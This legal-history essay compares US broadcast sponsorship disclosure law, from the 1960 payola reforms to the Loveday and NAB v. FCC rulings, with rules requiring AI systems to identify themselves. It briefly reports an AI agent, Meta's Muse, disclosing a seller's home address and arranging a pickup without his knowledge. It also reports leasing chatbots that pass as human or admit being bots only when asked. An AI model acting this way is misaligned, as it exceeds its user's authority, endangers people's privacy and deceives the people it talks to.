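# Broadcast sponsorship disclosure law as a template for requiring AI systems to identify themselves

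## Two disclosure duties: who is paying, and what is speaking

American sponsorship disclosure law requires speakers to tell their audience when someone has paid for the message. It began in 1927, when Congress made radio stations announce who had paid for or supplied what they broadcast. Regulators later extended the duty to television, and a separate rule now covers people paid to promote products on social media. AI disclosure law, which is much newer, requires the companies behind chatbots and similar systems to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The European Union's version has applied since 2 August 2026, and many US states have passed their own. Some legal scholars have proposed sponsorship law as a model for AI disclosure, although the two address different kinds of concealment.

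The older duty, to disclose who is paying, comes from radio. Wesley Hopkins, a disc jockey at KYW in Cleveland, admitted during congressional hearings in 1960 that record companies had paid him $12,000 over the previous two years. The payments were called "listening fees", for judging the commercial prospects of records, according to *The payola scandal heats up*, an article from the History channel. Tom Clay of WJBK in Detroit had lost his job a few months earlier after admitting to taking nearly $8,000 a year. Television Digest (1959) quoted his explanation: "It is part of the business." Listeners could easily suppose that a disc jockey played a record because he liked it or because it was popular. They had no way of knowing that a company with records to sell had an interest in the choice. An announcement would have disclosed that interest and named the company.

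The newer duty is to disclose what is speaking. The New York Times' *When Your Building Super Is an A.I. Bot* (2024) described a chatbot named "Lisa" that answered prospective tenants' questions at the District at Cypress Waters, a complex of 814 apartments and town homes in Dallas. The property manager had chosen a professional and informative personality for Lisa, and the complex did not tell tenants or prospective tenants that they were dealing with AI. Anyone who contacts a leasing office already knows that it wants to rent out apartments. A notice would tell the prospective tenant that no human being is writing the replies.

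### The terms

US broadcasters must announce when material was paid for, and by whom, a duty called *sponsorship identification*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, enforces it. Taking the money is legal if the station discloses it. In an example from the FCC's guidance, a record company pays a station to play its records, which breaks no disclosure rule so long as the station makes the announcement when it plays them. The offence is *payola*, undisclosed payment to a station or its staff for airing particular material, usually music. Kielbowicz and Lawson (2004), in *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting*, a history of the rules up to 1963, stress how little the duty restricts broadcasters, who may air what they like provided the audience learns who is behind it.

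The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of American commerce, applies a similar idea to celebrities and influencers. They must disclose any *material connection* with the company whose product they endorse. A material connection is a tie, such as payment, that the audience does not expect and that could affect how much weight it gives the endorsement.

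In everyday use, "transparency" covers three kinds of notice that are useful to separate for AI systems. An *AI identity disclosure* tells people that they are dealing with an AI system, not a human. A *principal disclosure* names whoever the speaker, human or AI, is acting for. An *intent disclosure* states what a message or system is meant to get its audience to think or do. The table shows how each might read in the two cases above.

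| Notice | On Hopkins's show | From Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Your host is a human being." (Nobody doubted it.) | "I am an AI system." |
| Principal | "This record company paid for the song you are hearing." | "I act for the managers of this complex." (Most people assume so.) |
| Intent | "The company wants you to buy the record." | "I am here to get you to sign a lease." |

The new information is in the principal row for the radio show and in the identity row for Dallas. The difference matters because a listener who learns that a record company paid for a song can work out the motive. "I am an AI system" gives no comparable clue, since it would be true of both a bot that sells apartments and one that books dental appointments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) make this point about the EU's chatbot rule in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Under that rule, people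 learn that they are dealing with a machine but not what its purpose is. They contrast the rule with the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to carry a label and the sponsor's name.

American broadcast law faced the same distinctions early. When Congress was drafting the 1927 provision, Representative Emanuel Celler wanted stations to label paid matter "advertising", which comes close to an intent disclosure. Congress instead required stations to announce that a named party had paid for the material or furnished it. In 1944 the FCC added that a station that knew an agent was buying time for someone else had to name that other party. In 1950 it dealt with sponsors who described their trade but withheld their names. The commission ruled that "This program is sponsored by the Sink Man" was inadequate because listeners were entitled to the name of the company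 or at least its brand. Many AI notices have the same gap, since they identify the speaker as an AI but leave out whose AI it is.

A person can also know whom a speaker represents without knowing that the speaker is an AI. In September 2026, Meta's AI agent Muse, which runs errands for users, gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge (Sataua, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, Fortune, 2026). The buyer believed throughout that he was talking to the seller, according to *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. He was right about the principal, the man selling the keyboard, so disclosing only the principal would not have corrected his mistake about what was answering him.

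### The argument for borrowing the older law

Kielbowicz and Lawson trace the 1927 radio provision to a postal law of 1912, which required publishers who received cheap postage to mark paid articles as "advertisement". Both laws attached the duty to a privilege: subsidised mail for publishers and use of the public airwaves for stations. A company that runs a chatbot holds no such privilege, so that part of the rationale does not apply to it. A disclosure duty for chatbots may not need that rationale, because the FTC's rule for influencers does not depend on a privilege either.

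Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, rest their comparison on the influencer rule. If a paid celebrity must disclose the payment, they reason, it seems about as reasonable to make a commercial bot disclose that it is automated. They confine the point to particular settings such as commerce and elections, and doubt that any single justification could cover every bot. Written out in full, the argument that a borrowed rule would work needs four premises:

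1. Audiences judge a message partly by its source.
2. Speakers gain by hiding the source.
3. A notice corrects the audience's belief about the source.
4. A regulator can detect missing notices.

If all four premises hold, requiring disclosure should leave audiences better informed, and speakers probably won't disclose unless the law makes them. Each premise could be true of paid speech and false of AI, or the reverse, because "source" refers to whose interest is behind the speech in the first case and to what kind of speaker produced it in the second.

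That difference matters most for premise 1. Payment gives a speaker a motive to distort the truth, so a sensible listener discounts paid praise. Being a machine is not a motive, though people may care about it for other reasons. Ray Weng, a programmer who encountered AI leasing agents while looking for an apartment in New York, told The New York Times that he would rather deal with a person because a lease is a big commitment. One renter's preference is weak evidence about audiences in general. Better evidence comes from controlled experiments that keep the message the same and vary only what people learn about its source.

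Sellers are sometimes open about the gain from hiding that an AI is speaking (premise 2). EliseAI, a New York company whose virtual assistants answer renters for many large American landlords, had a marketing page in 2024, *Automated Email Communications*, that described visitors arriving at the leasing office and asking to meet "Elise". "They think she's a real person," it read, and it credited Elise with the momentum needed "to close the sale". The page shows what the company thought would appeal to landlords, but it doesn't show that the mistake produced the sales, since a renter might be just as pleased with any assistant that answers within minutes after hours. Still, the design of the company's rent-collection bot was consistent with the pitch. Bisnow's *Multifamily Giants Turning To AI For Rent Collections*, from December 2024, described the bot as introducing itself with a human name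 and disclosing that it was a virtual assistant only when a tenant asked directly.

The urge to hide also varies. Early radio sponsors wanted their names on the air as often as possible, and for nearly twenty years regulators found the 1927 rule largely irrelevant. Historical records of what payers spent to stay unnamed would settle premise 2 if combined with field evidence on whether companies disclose when the law lets them choose, and how their sales change when they do.

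Premise 3, that a notice corrects the audience's belief, depends on four conditions. Some of the audience must hold a false belief, they must become aware of the notice, they must understand it, and it must address that belief. Experiments can test these conditions separately. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk with the same persuasive chatbot and varied only the notice: none, an AI label, or the label together with the bot's aim and instructions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied shopping and measured both how far a chatbot could steer purchases and whether buyers realised that it was doing so.

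The two duties seem to differ most in how violations are detected. Payola involves at least two parties, either of whom may keep records or talk, but outsiders seldom see the transaction. The FCC asks anyone who files a complaint to explain why they believe money or something else of value changed hands, which a listener at home can rarely do. An unlabelled chatbot involves no bribe, and its users have only the conversation as evidence. Weng found out because agents in two different buildings had the same name and gave the same answers. An investigator can start a conversation with a chatbot and see whether a notice appears, which is easier than tracing a payment, but this test works only if the investigator already knows that the other party is a machine. Lamo and Calo raise the converse problem that a person wrongly accused of being a bot may have to reveal who they are to prove otherwise.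 The evidence on premise 4 consists of enforcement cases, counts of how much paid promotion goes undisclosed, and tests of deployed AI systems.

Legal texts and court rulings determine what each duty covers and whether an American government may impose it at all, so a rule could satisfy all four premises and still be struck down in court.

### Three aims a notice can serve

"Does disclosure work?" has no single answer, because people want different things from it.

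One aim is to respect a right to know. Kielbowicz and Lawson find that American labelling laws as a whole rest on the principle that people are entitled to know when someone is trying to persuade them, and who. Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point about chatbots to The New York Times, warning that people could take the deception as disrespectful and saying that a bot should announce itself at the start. On this view, a notice succeeds if the person receives it in time and in plain words, even if it doesn't change their mind.

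Another aim is to correct a false belief. The FCC's ruling on the Sink Man cited the public's right to know, but it also described the purpose of the law as preventing "a fraud being perpetrated on the listening public". Fraud requires someone to be fooled. A notice meets this aim if more people hold a true belief after it than before, so even a clear notice fails if everyone already knew. Lamo and Calo recall ELLEgirlBuddy, an instant-messaging bot of the early 2000s that posed as a teenager, chatted with teenage girls and encouraged them to visit a magazine's website. Few of the girls mistook it for a person, but many talked to it at length, and the company could study the transcripts to learn about its advertising audience. Telling the girls that they were talking to an AI would have respected their right to know but corrected few false beliefs, and it would not have revealed the commercial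 use of their conversations.

The third aim is to reduce influence, which researchers can test by comparing what people think or buy with and without the notice. Some concealment involves hardly any influence to reduce. Google's Duplex, unveiled in 2018, could telephone a restaurant or hairdresser and book a table or an appointment in a voice with "ums" and pauses. A receptionist might well feel entitled to know that the caller was software, but the call was only meant to make a booking. In other cases there is real influence, but a notice doesn't reduce it. Political bots can pad a candidate's following or push a topic onto a platform's trending list, and Lamo and Calo point out that they could still do so if every account were labeled, because the harm comes from their numbers.

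Reducing influence is also the aim that fits American law least well. Courts give governments some room to make sellers state plain facts, but are warier when the compelled message seems designed to change behaviour. Two federal appeals courts disagreed over whether graphic warnings on cigarette packets stated plain facts or tried to change behaviour. Less influence is not always better, either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments might use persuasive chatbots to inform the public, and a notice that made people resist accurate advice would leave them worse off. If an experiment finds people just as persuaded with a notice as without one, that is evidence against a rule meant to weaken persuasion, but not against a rule meant to let people know what they are talking to.

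## The payola and quiz-show scandals and the law they produced

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927 mainly to stop stations from drowning out one another's signals, and only one section put any condition on advertising. That section, the sponsor-announcement rule, covered anything of value given or promised to "the station so broadcasting". Congress kept the wording almost unchanged in 1934 as section 317 of the Communications Act, the law that created the FCC. Kielbowicz and Lawson found no sign that anyone in Congress discussed it. The phrase "the station so broadcasting" turned out to be the rule's weak point because it did not cover payments to disc jockeys.

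For a long time nobody had reason to notice, because early sponsors were so eager for credit that they put their names in program titles. Before 1944 the FCC mentioned the section in only one annual report, which recorded three complaints.

### Political sponsors come first

The first sponsors who strongly wanted to hide their identity were promoting ideas rather than products. During the Second World War, labour unions complained that stations were airing business groups' views without identifying the source. Some stations carried the series *Businessmen Look to the Future* without saying that it came from the National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby. Others credited programs to a "Citizens Committee" or a "Civic League". In the 1944 election campaign, both parties sent out recorded spots, which some stations introduced only as "political announcements". Morris Ernst, a lawyer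 for the American Civil Liberties Union, complained to the FCC that unlabelled Republican spots were a fraud on the public.

In December 1944 the FCC issued its first detailed disclosure rules. A station airing a political or public-affairs program had to identify whoever had supplied it, even if the supplier had provided only a free script or recording. For ordinary commercial programs, the stations' main source of income, the FCC first proposed a fixed wording, that the sponsor "paid for or furnished" the show. After broadcasters and advertising agencies objected, it settled for any mention of the company or its product. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's trade body, welcomed the stricter political rule because it stopped advocacy groups from taking advantage of a station's reputation.

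The FCC enforced disclosure rules mildly even when the material was political. In 1958 the manufacturers' association paid a Washington television station to film daily summaries of Senate hearings on a bitter strike at Kohler, a maker of plumbing fixtures. It offered the films to other stations for $475 and, when they declined to pay, gave them away. The script did not mention the association. The FCC reviewed the conduct of at least 28 stations and faulted even those that had only relayed another station's feed, reasoning that the content should have made them suspicious. It took no action beyond putting a note in each station's licence file.

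### The hearings of 1959 and 1960

Payola came to light through a House subcommittee's investigation, in the autumn of 1959, of television quiz shows whose producers had fixed the results. Viewers of those shows were misled about the contest but knew who the sponsor was, because its name came up constantly. One case, though, did involve a hidden sponsor. A department store owner had paid the producer of *The $64,000 Question* $10,000 to take an employee as a contestant, so that the employee could mention the store. Around the same time Burton Lane, the president of a songwriters' guild, wrote to the subcommittee that "commercial bribery" was deciding what music many stations played, and the subcommittee widened its inquiry.

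The hearings on payola and related practices took up 19 days over four months and included 57 witnesses, according to Notice & Comment's *NAB v. FCC*, a legal commentary. Across the country, 335 disc jockeys admitted to receiving a total of more than $263,000. That averages about $785 each, which is surprisingly little. The magazine Performing Songwriter puts a typical deal for a mid-level disc jockey at $50 a week per record, and at that rate a single record would have paid $785 in under four months. Either most of the 335 took money only occasionally or they admitted to less than they took, so the total is best read as a minimum.

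Two of the country's best-known disc jockeys fared very differently in the payola scandal. Alan Freed, who did as much as anyone to bring rock and roll to American radio, refused to sign an affidavit that he had never accepted payola. New York prosecutors charged him with commercial bribery, and he pleaded guilty. He later faced federal tax charges and died broke before that case ended. Buccafusco and García (2022), in *Pay-to-Playlist*, compare his story with that of Dick Clark, the host of the television show *American Bandstand*. The subcommittee's chairman called Clark "a fine young man", and Clark hosted the show for nearly thirty more years.

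Some writers attribute the contrast to Freed's abrasive manner, and others to race. Freed hosted interracial shows and played Black musicians' original records when many stations would play only white performers' covers. Both explanations may be right, but the hearings don't show how much each mattered.

The more important difference for disclosure law is how each man profited. Freed's offence was taking payments. Clark denied taking any, and he had little need to, because he reportedly had stakes in six music publishers, seven record companies and a talent agency, among other firms. His companies held the copyrights to 160 songs, which he played substantially more often after acquiring them. Clark hired a statistician to dispute the pattern, and the subcommittee called government statisticians to defend it. Its staff concluded that he had pushed songs in which he had an interest. Viewers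 of *American Bandstand* had as much reason to want to know about that interest as about a bribe, but a rule triggered by outside payments could not cover it. ABC, Clark's network, made him sell his music holdings, though no disclosure rule required it to.

### How Congress rewrote the rule

At the end of December 1959, the Attorney General sent President Eisenhower a 71-page report on deceptive practices in broadcasting. He blamed "naked commercial selfishness" for much of what went on the air. He thought the FCC's existing rules already covered the worst kinds of payola, which would mean that the law was adequate but the FCC had failed to use it.

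There was plenty of evidence of regulatory failure. Most commissioners were Eisenhower appointees who disliked interfering with program content, and commissioners routinely accepted gifts, including colour television sets, from the companies they licensed. The chairman, John Doerfer, resigned in March 1960 after Congress learned that he had lied about his private contacts with one of those companies. The law also had a gap. Buccafusco and García believe most payola was legal at the time, because section 317 applied to money that reached the station and the record companies were paying its employees. Nobody had settled whether a payment to a disc jockey counted as an "indirect" payment to his employer.

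On 16 March 1960, the FCC, under a new chairman, issued a notice reinterpreting the disclosure duty to cover payments and gifts to the employees who chose programs. It also decided that free records, props and other material could require an announcement. Almost every radio station in the country accepted free records. Read strictly, the notice would have required stations to interrupt their music repeatedly to say who had supplied the records.

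The industry strongly opposed the notice. The commission received about 500 comments, reportedly one of the largest responses it had ever had. The trade magazine *Broadcasting* asked whether newspapers would now have to label every story that drew on a free press release. At the NAB's convention in April, the five commissioners who attended gave four conflicting interpretations of the notice, which the commission had issued a month earlier.

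Broadcasters took their case to Congress, which was already preparing to amend the law. Lawyers for the NAB and the three networks helped the House Commerce Committee with the wording. The Act that passed in September 1960 overruled the FCC by exempting the routine use of free records and props, but it also extended the duty to disclose beyond the station to its employees and the people who supplied its programs.

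The hearings had given Congress reasons to extend the disclosure duty beyond stations. Station managers testified repeatedly that they had not always known what their staff were taking. They had an obvious motive to plead ignorance, but the House committee accepted that stations had let disc jockeys choose the music, so a duty on the station alone missed the people who made the decision. Television had a similar problem with producers. Advertisers had once controlled the shows they sponsored, but by the mid-1950s film studios and independent producers were making many of them, and a producer could take money for a plug before any station saw the film.

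Congress responded by adding section 508, which required everyone who paid or accepted money for a hidden promotion to report it to the next party in the chain until the information reached the station. Those who failed to report it faced a fine or prison. The station would then make the announcement. This design is sensible whenever one party addresses the audience and another knows the facts. That can also happen with a chatbot, when one company builds the system and another offers it to customers.

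The industry also did much to shape the details that determined how much the new law would change. The House committee's report listed 27 examples of what did and did not need an announcement. Broadcasters' representatives had worked them out with FCC staff and the committee, and the FCC adopted them all in its final rules in 1963. The FCC had also proposed to treat every new cinema film as if it would end up on television. The studios objected that nobody would pay for a plug that might be broadcast years later, when the product could be off the market, and the FCC gave way, exempting films made primarily for cinemas.

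While writing these rules, the FCC heard from agents who placed products in shows for a living. Payment was usually in kind, such as a case of whiskey or a gift certificate. When it was cash, the agents said, it averaged $100 and never exceeded $600. The networks had more money at stake. CBS had reacted to the scandals by buying the prizes for its giveaway shows instead of accepting them free from manufacturers, but it went back to trading publicity for prizes because of the cost, which was $100,000 a year for one daytime program. Savings of that size help explain why broadcasters fought so hard for the exemption.

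The rules still did not cover conflicts of interest like Clark's. In May 1961 the FCC proposed that stations announce when they, their main owners or their staff had a financial interest in something they promoted. The commission reasoned that listeners were equally entitled to know about a motive that nobody had paid to create. A law firm for the industry responded by asking whether a station that aired a comedian's sketch about a telephone call would have to announce that its janitor owned fifty shares of AT&T. The industry had serious grounds for objecting, since stations would have had to track the changing investments of all their employees. Broadcasters suggested narrower versions, such as limiting the rule to substantial interests or to employees who had influenced the program in question. The FCC adopted none of them, and the effort stalled after its chairman, Newton Minow, left in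 1963.

The three-year process that produced the 1963 rules drew fourteen formal comments, nine from industry and five from members of Congress. By then hardly anyone was speaking for listeners. Public anger had put the subject on the agenda in 1959, but the companies that would have to comply shaped most of the text. This history is well documented, because the surviving drafts, petitions and hearing records show how each loophole came to light, who wanted it closed and who got to keep one. But it covers only one country, so we can only guess whether another legislature would go the same way, though the incentives don't look peculiar to radio.

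### Coase's defence of payola

The best-known critic of the 1960 law is the economist Ronald Coase, who later won the Nobel Prize. In *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting* (1979), he argued that payola was an ordinary price. Sidak and Kronemyer, who later studied the record industry's promotion methods, summarise his reasoning. Every time a station plays a song, it advertises a record that somebody is selling. That advertising is valuable and scarce, so if stations don't charge for it openly, record companies will find another way to bid for it. And a company with a limited budget has no reason to spend it promoting bad records. Airtime was in fact scarce. *The Ghost of Alan Freed* (Repyneck, 2006) cites an estimate from the 1980s that a Top 40 station might receive fifty or more new singles a week and have room for three or four.

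Coase also thought that the campaign against payola served established firms. The music industry had been trying to suppress the practice since the 1890s, long before radio. In 1917, twenty-five of the largest music publishers formed an association that threatened members with fines of up to $5,000 for paying performers to use their songs. The effort failed, as did a later attempt to enlist the FTC. The publishers said they worried that paid performers would inflict bad music on the public, but ending the payments would also have made promotion cheaper for the publishers.

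The 1950s fit this account. Maloney's *Payola*, a set of economics lecture notes that draws on Coase, reports that four big record companies (Capitol, Columbia, Decca and RCA Victor) had 78 percent of the top-ten hits between 1948 and 1955, but 40 percent by 1957 and only 34 percent by 1959. ASCAP was the older of two bodies that collected royalties for songwriters and publishers. Its share of those hits fell from 68 percent to between 20 and 30 percent as listeners turned to rock and roll, much of which its younger rival BMI had signed. ASCAP blamed payola and pressed for government inquiries. Small labels tended to defend the practice because they could afford to pay a local disc jockey, whereas the big companies could go over his head to the station's owners.

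Coase accused Congress of legislating without considering the consequences. "No attempt was made to understand the phenomenon under consideration," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Katunich's *Time to Quit Paying the Payola Piper* (2002). His argument still draws both support and ridicule. Truth on the Market's *Why Spitzer's Payola Attacks Will Harm Consumers* (2006), written against a later New York investigation, argues that paying for airplay should be about as objectionable as any other advertising. When another economist repeated Coase's case in the Financial Times, Bertram's *Department of You Couldn't Make This Up* (2005) ridiculed it as the claim that bribes are good because they help the people who take them to learn what is best.

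A serious reply to the ridicule is that a record company paying a disc jockey gets his apparent recommendation as well as three minutes of airtime. The FCC made a similar point in 1960 about programs that accepted free travel. Viewers might reasonably think that a station had spent a lot of money to film a place because the place deserved it. Buccafusco and García give the example of a wine magazine whose readers trust a high score, not knowing that the producer got it by buying advertisements.

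Buccafusco and García doubt that payola harms listeners in this way, at least on today's streaming services, because people often end up liking what they hear, paid for or not, and can easily switch to something else. They describe an experiment in which the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts let thousands of people sample songs online and showed many of them a popularity ranking that had been secretly reversed. Songs that earlier visitors had liked least did surprisingly well, and the real favourites did badly. Buccafusco and García take this as evidence that songs have no fixed merit for payola to distort. But the experiment also suggests that listeners rely on what they believe other people like. If listeners take frequent airplay as a sign of popularity, bought airplay misleads them even though they can hear the song for themselves.

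### What the historical record supports

Coase's claim about rivals explains how the investigation started better than it explains the resulting law. The letter that turned the House subcommittee towards payola came from the head of a songwriters' guild, and ASCAP had been lobbying for years. But ASCAP wanted payola stopped, and it objected unsuccessfully that letting stations take money as long as they announced it amounted to approving the practice. The broadcasters, who were most closely involved in the wording, got a law that left paid airplay legal. The market shares show that the big companies had a motive to oppose payola, but they don't show that payola caused those companies' decline, since public taste was changing at the same time.

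His claim about price also has a gap, because a station could sell airtime to the highest bidder, announce the payment, and play the same records. His argument is therefore much stronger against a ban than against a duty to disclose. Katunich notes that stations rarely make such announcements, partly because they interrupt the program and partly because stations want to look impartial. The second reason suggests that stations benefit from secrecy, which is hard to explain if they sell only airtime. This supports the premise that speakers gain by hiding the source, although nobody has separated this motive from the wish to avoid interrupting the program.

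The claim that listeners were deceived is harder to check, because the hearings proved concealment but there is little evidence of what listeners believed. The outrage suggests that many had assumed disc jockeys chose records freely, yet magazines had published accounts of payola in the mid-1950s, and some listeners may not have cared. The 1960 law did not create a useful before-and-after comparison either. Few stations announced paid records, and payola continued more discreetly, as Hajduk (2022) describes in *U.S. Congress Investigates Payola in Pop Music Industry*. Because hardly anyone heard a disclosure, the history cannot settle whether disclosure corrects an audience's beliefs.

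*The Competitive Effects of "Consideration Payments"* (Rennhoff, 2009) treats the 1960 law as in effect a ban, and finds that musical variety and record sales both fell after it, while smaller labels may have benefited. The first two results favour Coase, but the third, if it holds, counts against the idea that suppressing payola protected the big companies. All three come from a single change in the law at a turbulent time for pop music, and other effects of the scandal could have produced the same pattern. Nervous station managers took the choice of records away from disc jockeys and centralised it, which some observers credit with the rise of the Top 40 format. Centralisation alone could have narrowed what people heard. Sales are also a poor measure of deception, since people can buy fewer records without learning who paid for the ones on the air.

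## How broadcast sponsorship rules work, and what courts have made of them

The law that Congress rewrote in 1960 still governs American radio and television. Section 317 of the Communications Act requires stations to announce paid material, and Section 508 covers everyone else in the chain of payment. The FCC sets out the details in rule 73.1212, *Sponsorship identification; list retention; related requirements*.

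### What a station must announce

When a station broadcasts something for which anyone has given or promised it money, a service or anything else of value, it must announce that the material was paid for or supplied, and by whom. The law covers indirect payments and sets no minimum amount. The station must make the announcement at the time of the broadcast, so a notice on its website would not be enough. In television advertisements about candidates, the letters identifying the sponsor must be at least four percent as tall as the picture and stay on screen for at least four seconds. The rule sets no comparable standard for radio, such as a maximum speed for reading the sponsor's name.

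Stations have extra duties when they air political programs or programs on controversial issues. They must still identify anyone who supplies a free script or recording for these programs, a duty that dates from 1944. They must announce this at the beginning and end of the program, or just once if it lasts five minutes or less. When an organisation pays for or supplies the material, the station must also keep a list of the organisation's chief officers or directors open to the public for two years. A listener could therefore find out who ran an unfamiliar "Citizens Committee", though the list would not show who funded it.

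When a sponsor acts through an agent, the station must also name the sponsor rather than the agent. In 1944 the FCC applied this only where the station knew of the arrangement, but since 1975 the rule has also covered any sponsor the station could identify through reasonable diligence. The FCC made that change after losing a case described in *Loveday v. Federal Communications Commission* (1983), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In the earlier case, an advertising agency had bought time on WHAS, a Kentucky broadcaster, for a program attacking Albert Chandler, a former governor who was running again. The agency first told the station that "The Business Friends for Breathitt", named after Chandler's opponent, would pay, but within a week it changed the name to "The Committee for Good Government". WHAS aired the program under the second name, although it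 had good reason to know that the Breathitt campaign was paying.

The FCC fined WHAS in 1964, but the courts refused to enforce the fine because another part of the rule let a station name whoever formally paid. The commission changed the wording eight years after losing the appeal.

### When no announcement is needed

The exemption for free props does not apply when the supplier provides the item in exchange for a mention beyond what its use in the program reasonably calls for.

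The House committee's 1960 report used the example of a car to show when a station must make an announcement. If a manufacturer lends a current model to a mystery program and the detective chases a villain in it, the station need not announce anything. It must make an announcement if the producer gets to keep the car, or if the manufacturer lent it in exchange for a line in which the villain compliments its speed. The report treated free records similarly. A record company may send a station the copies it needs for broadcasting, but if it sends 50 or 100 copies of one release on the understanding that the station will play it, the surplus counts as payment.

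In these examples, the terms of the deal determine whether an announcement is required. A viewer would see the same chase whether the producer returned the car or kept it, so only someone who knows those terms can tell that an announcement is missing.

Under the *obviousness exception*, a station need not add a separate notice to an ordinary commercial if the audience can already tell that somebody paid for it and who that was. A soap advertisement satisfies the rule by naming the soap or its maker once, at any point, as long as the mention clearly identifies a sponsor. The Sink Man's advertisement failed because it left out who he was. If a character in a drama praised a soap by name, viewers could take the line as part of the script and not realize that somebody had paid for it.

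The FCC may also waive announcements when the public interest does not require them. It has done so for classified advertisements placed by individuals, but not for those placed by businesses. The station instead keeps a list of the individuals' names and addresses for two years and shows it to anyone with a legitimate interest. This protects their privacy but still allows them to be traced.

### Who must tell the station

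Under section 508, a station employee who accepts money to get something on the air must tell the station, and so must the person who pays. Anyone who pays or takes money to put something into a program during production must tell the recipient's employer, the person for whom the program is being made, or the station. Anyone who supplies the program must pass on whatever they know about such payments. All of these disclosures must come before the broadcast.

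Anyone who fails to make a required disclosure faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, for each violation. The Justice Department prosecutes these violations. The FCC can fine a station that fails to make a required announcement.

Section 317(c) requires the station itself to use "reasonable diligence" to get the information it needs for the disclosure from its employees and from others "with whom it deals directly". Congress did not define reasonable diligence, and most of the litigation has been about how far the duty extends.

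Suppose a record label pays an independent promoter $5,000 to get a song on the radio. The promoter gives $1,000 of it to a station's program director, who chooses the music. Because no money reaches the station itself, the law before 1960 might not have applied. Now the director and the promoter must each tell the station about the payment before the song airs.

The label's position is less clear. It did not itself pay the director, but it paid to have the song included in a program, which the production clause seems to cover. If it also sent the station the record, it had to pass on any payments it knew about. A label that paid a lump sum and deliberately did not ask where the money went could say it knew of no such payments.

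If the director discloses the payment, the station must treat it as if the station had received the money itself. It can either drop the song or play it and announce that somebody paid. Naming the promoter isn't enough if the station could learn by asking him that he works for the label. Giving the title and singer in the usual way isn't enough either, because listeners wouldn't take that as a sign of payment.

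If the director keeps quiet, whether the station is at fault depends on what it did to find out. A station that never asked its staff about payments has probably failed in its duty. A station that did ask has probably done enough if the director denied everything and nothing else looked suspicious. The director and the promoter have broken the law in either case, but listeners still hear the song without an announcement.

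### *Loveday*: tobacco money in California

The leading case on diligence arose from the campaign over Proposition 10, a measure on California's 1980 ballot that would have required separate smoking and non-smoking areas in most enclosed public places and workplaces. A committee called Californians Against Regulatory Excess bought radio and television advertisements against it, and stations credited the committee as the sponsor.

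Richard Kalish, who represented supporters of the measure, wrote to every station in the state to say that the tobacco industry was behind the committee. In a second letter he claimed that the industry had supplied 98 percent of the $389,099 in the committee's latest campaign finance report. He wanted the credit changed to "Paid for by the Tobacco Industry" and threatened legal action, but he enclosed no evidence. The committee's lawyer replied that tobacco companies had contributed but that the committee was not their agent. Of the 155 stations that had carried the advertisements, 58 answered Kalish, and apparently none changed the credit.

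His side asked the FCC to step in before the vote. By then the committee had admitted that virtually all its money came from tobacco companies. FCC staff still ruled for the stations, because they saw no conclusive evidence that the companies that paid for the advertising also controlled it. They added that crediting the tobacco industry would have been equally reasonable, so two stations could have run the same advertisement under different sponsors' names and both complied with the rules. Voters rejected Proposition 10, and the full commission later upheld the staff's ruling.

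The appeals court sided with the FCC in 1983. Judge Robert Bork, who wrote the opinion, took the words "with whom it deals directly" to mean that a station could generally satisfy the law by asking whoever was paying it. He found nothing in the records of 1927, 1934 or 1960 to suggest that Congress had wanted stations to investigate further. The FCC itself had advised a station in a 1946 letter to look into the funds of any speaker who wanted more airtime than he seemed able to afford. Bork thought this advice was too vague to help anyone and saw no sign that Congress had known of it.

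Bork also wrote that "[b]roadcast companies are not grand juries" and cannot compel anyone to produce documents or testify. Some stations had only one person on the premises. Many would refuse political advertisements altogether because of the expense of a real investigation and the risk of guessing wrong, and a campaign could silence its opponents by making baseless accusations about who was funding them. Bork thought a rule with these effects might raise First Amendment problems. He allowed, however, that if a challenger had a strong enough circumstantial case, a station might have to tell the named sponsor that it could not run the message without naming someone else.

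The practical objections are persuasive for a dispute like this one, with an election weeks away and two sides contradicting each other, but they do not explain why the credit was so uninformative. The committee had acknowledged the tobacco money when stations asked. Voters still heard only the committee's name because the FCC looked for proof of control before treating a funder as the true sponsor.

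### Foreign governments and the 2022 ruling

Bork's concern about guesswork left open whether the FCC could require a specific check that took only a few minutes. The FCC tried to require one in 2021. An arm of the Chinese government had leased almost all the airtime of a Washington-area station through a subsidiary and broadcast favourable programming without disclosing the connection. The commission also had information that Russia was paying middlemen to obtain American airtime for its state media. Stations had to name their sponsors but did not have to disclose a sponsor's ties to a foreign government.

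The FCC's *Sponsorship Identification Requirements for Foreign Government-Provided Programming* (2021) dealt with leases, in which a station hands over a block of time for someone else to fill. If a foreign government was behind the program, the station had to announce it. To find out, the station had to take five steps:

1. Tell the lessee, the party renting the time, about the rule.
2. Ask whether the lessee was a foreign governmental entity.
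3. Ask whether the lessee knew of any such entity that had helped make or distribute the program and had offered something to get it aired.
4. Search for the lessee's name in two federal sources.
5. Keep a record of having done all this.

The two sources were the Justice Department's register of foreign agents, who must register because they do political or publicity work for foreign interests, and the FCC's list of foreign media outlets based in the United States. The commission compared the search to a credit check. It argued that *Loveday* did not prevent it from requiring the search, because stations would know exactly what diligence meant and would not have to judge between conflicting accounts.

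The broadcasters' association sued over the search, and in *National Association of Broadcasters v. FCC* (2022) the D.C. Circuit held that the commission had no power to require it. Justia's summary of the case explains that the statute requires a station to seek information from two sources, its employees and the people it deals with directly, and that the FCC had added two more. The commission could use its general rulemaking power to fill gaps in the law, but not to change choices Congress had already made. The court held that section 317(c) creates "a duty of inquiry, not a duty of investigation", so the commission could not require the search even though it placed little burden on stations.

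Notice & Comment criticised the decision as rigidly attached to the text and unfamiliar with the text's history. One objection is to the court's inference that, because Congress told stations to ask certain people, the FCC could not make them look anywhere else. The statute does not prohibit the FCC from doing so.

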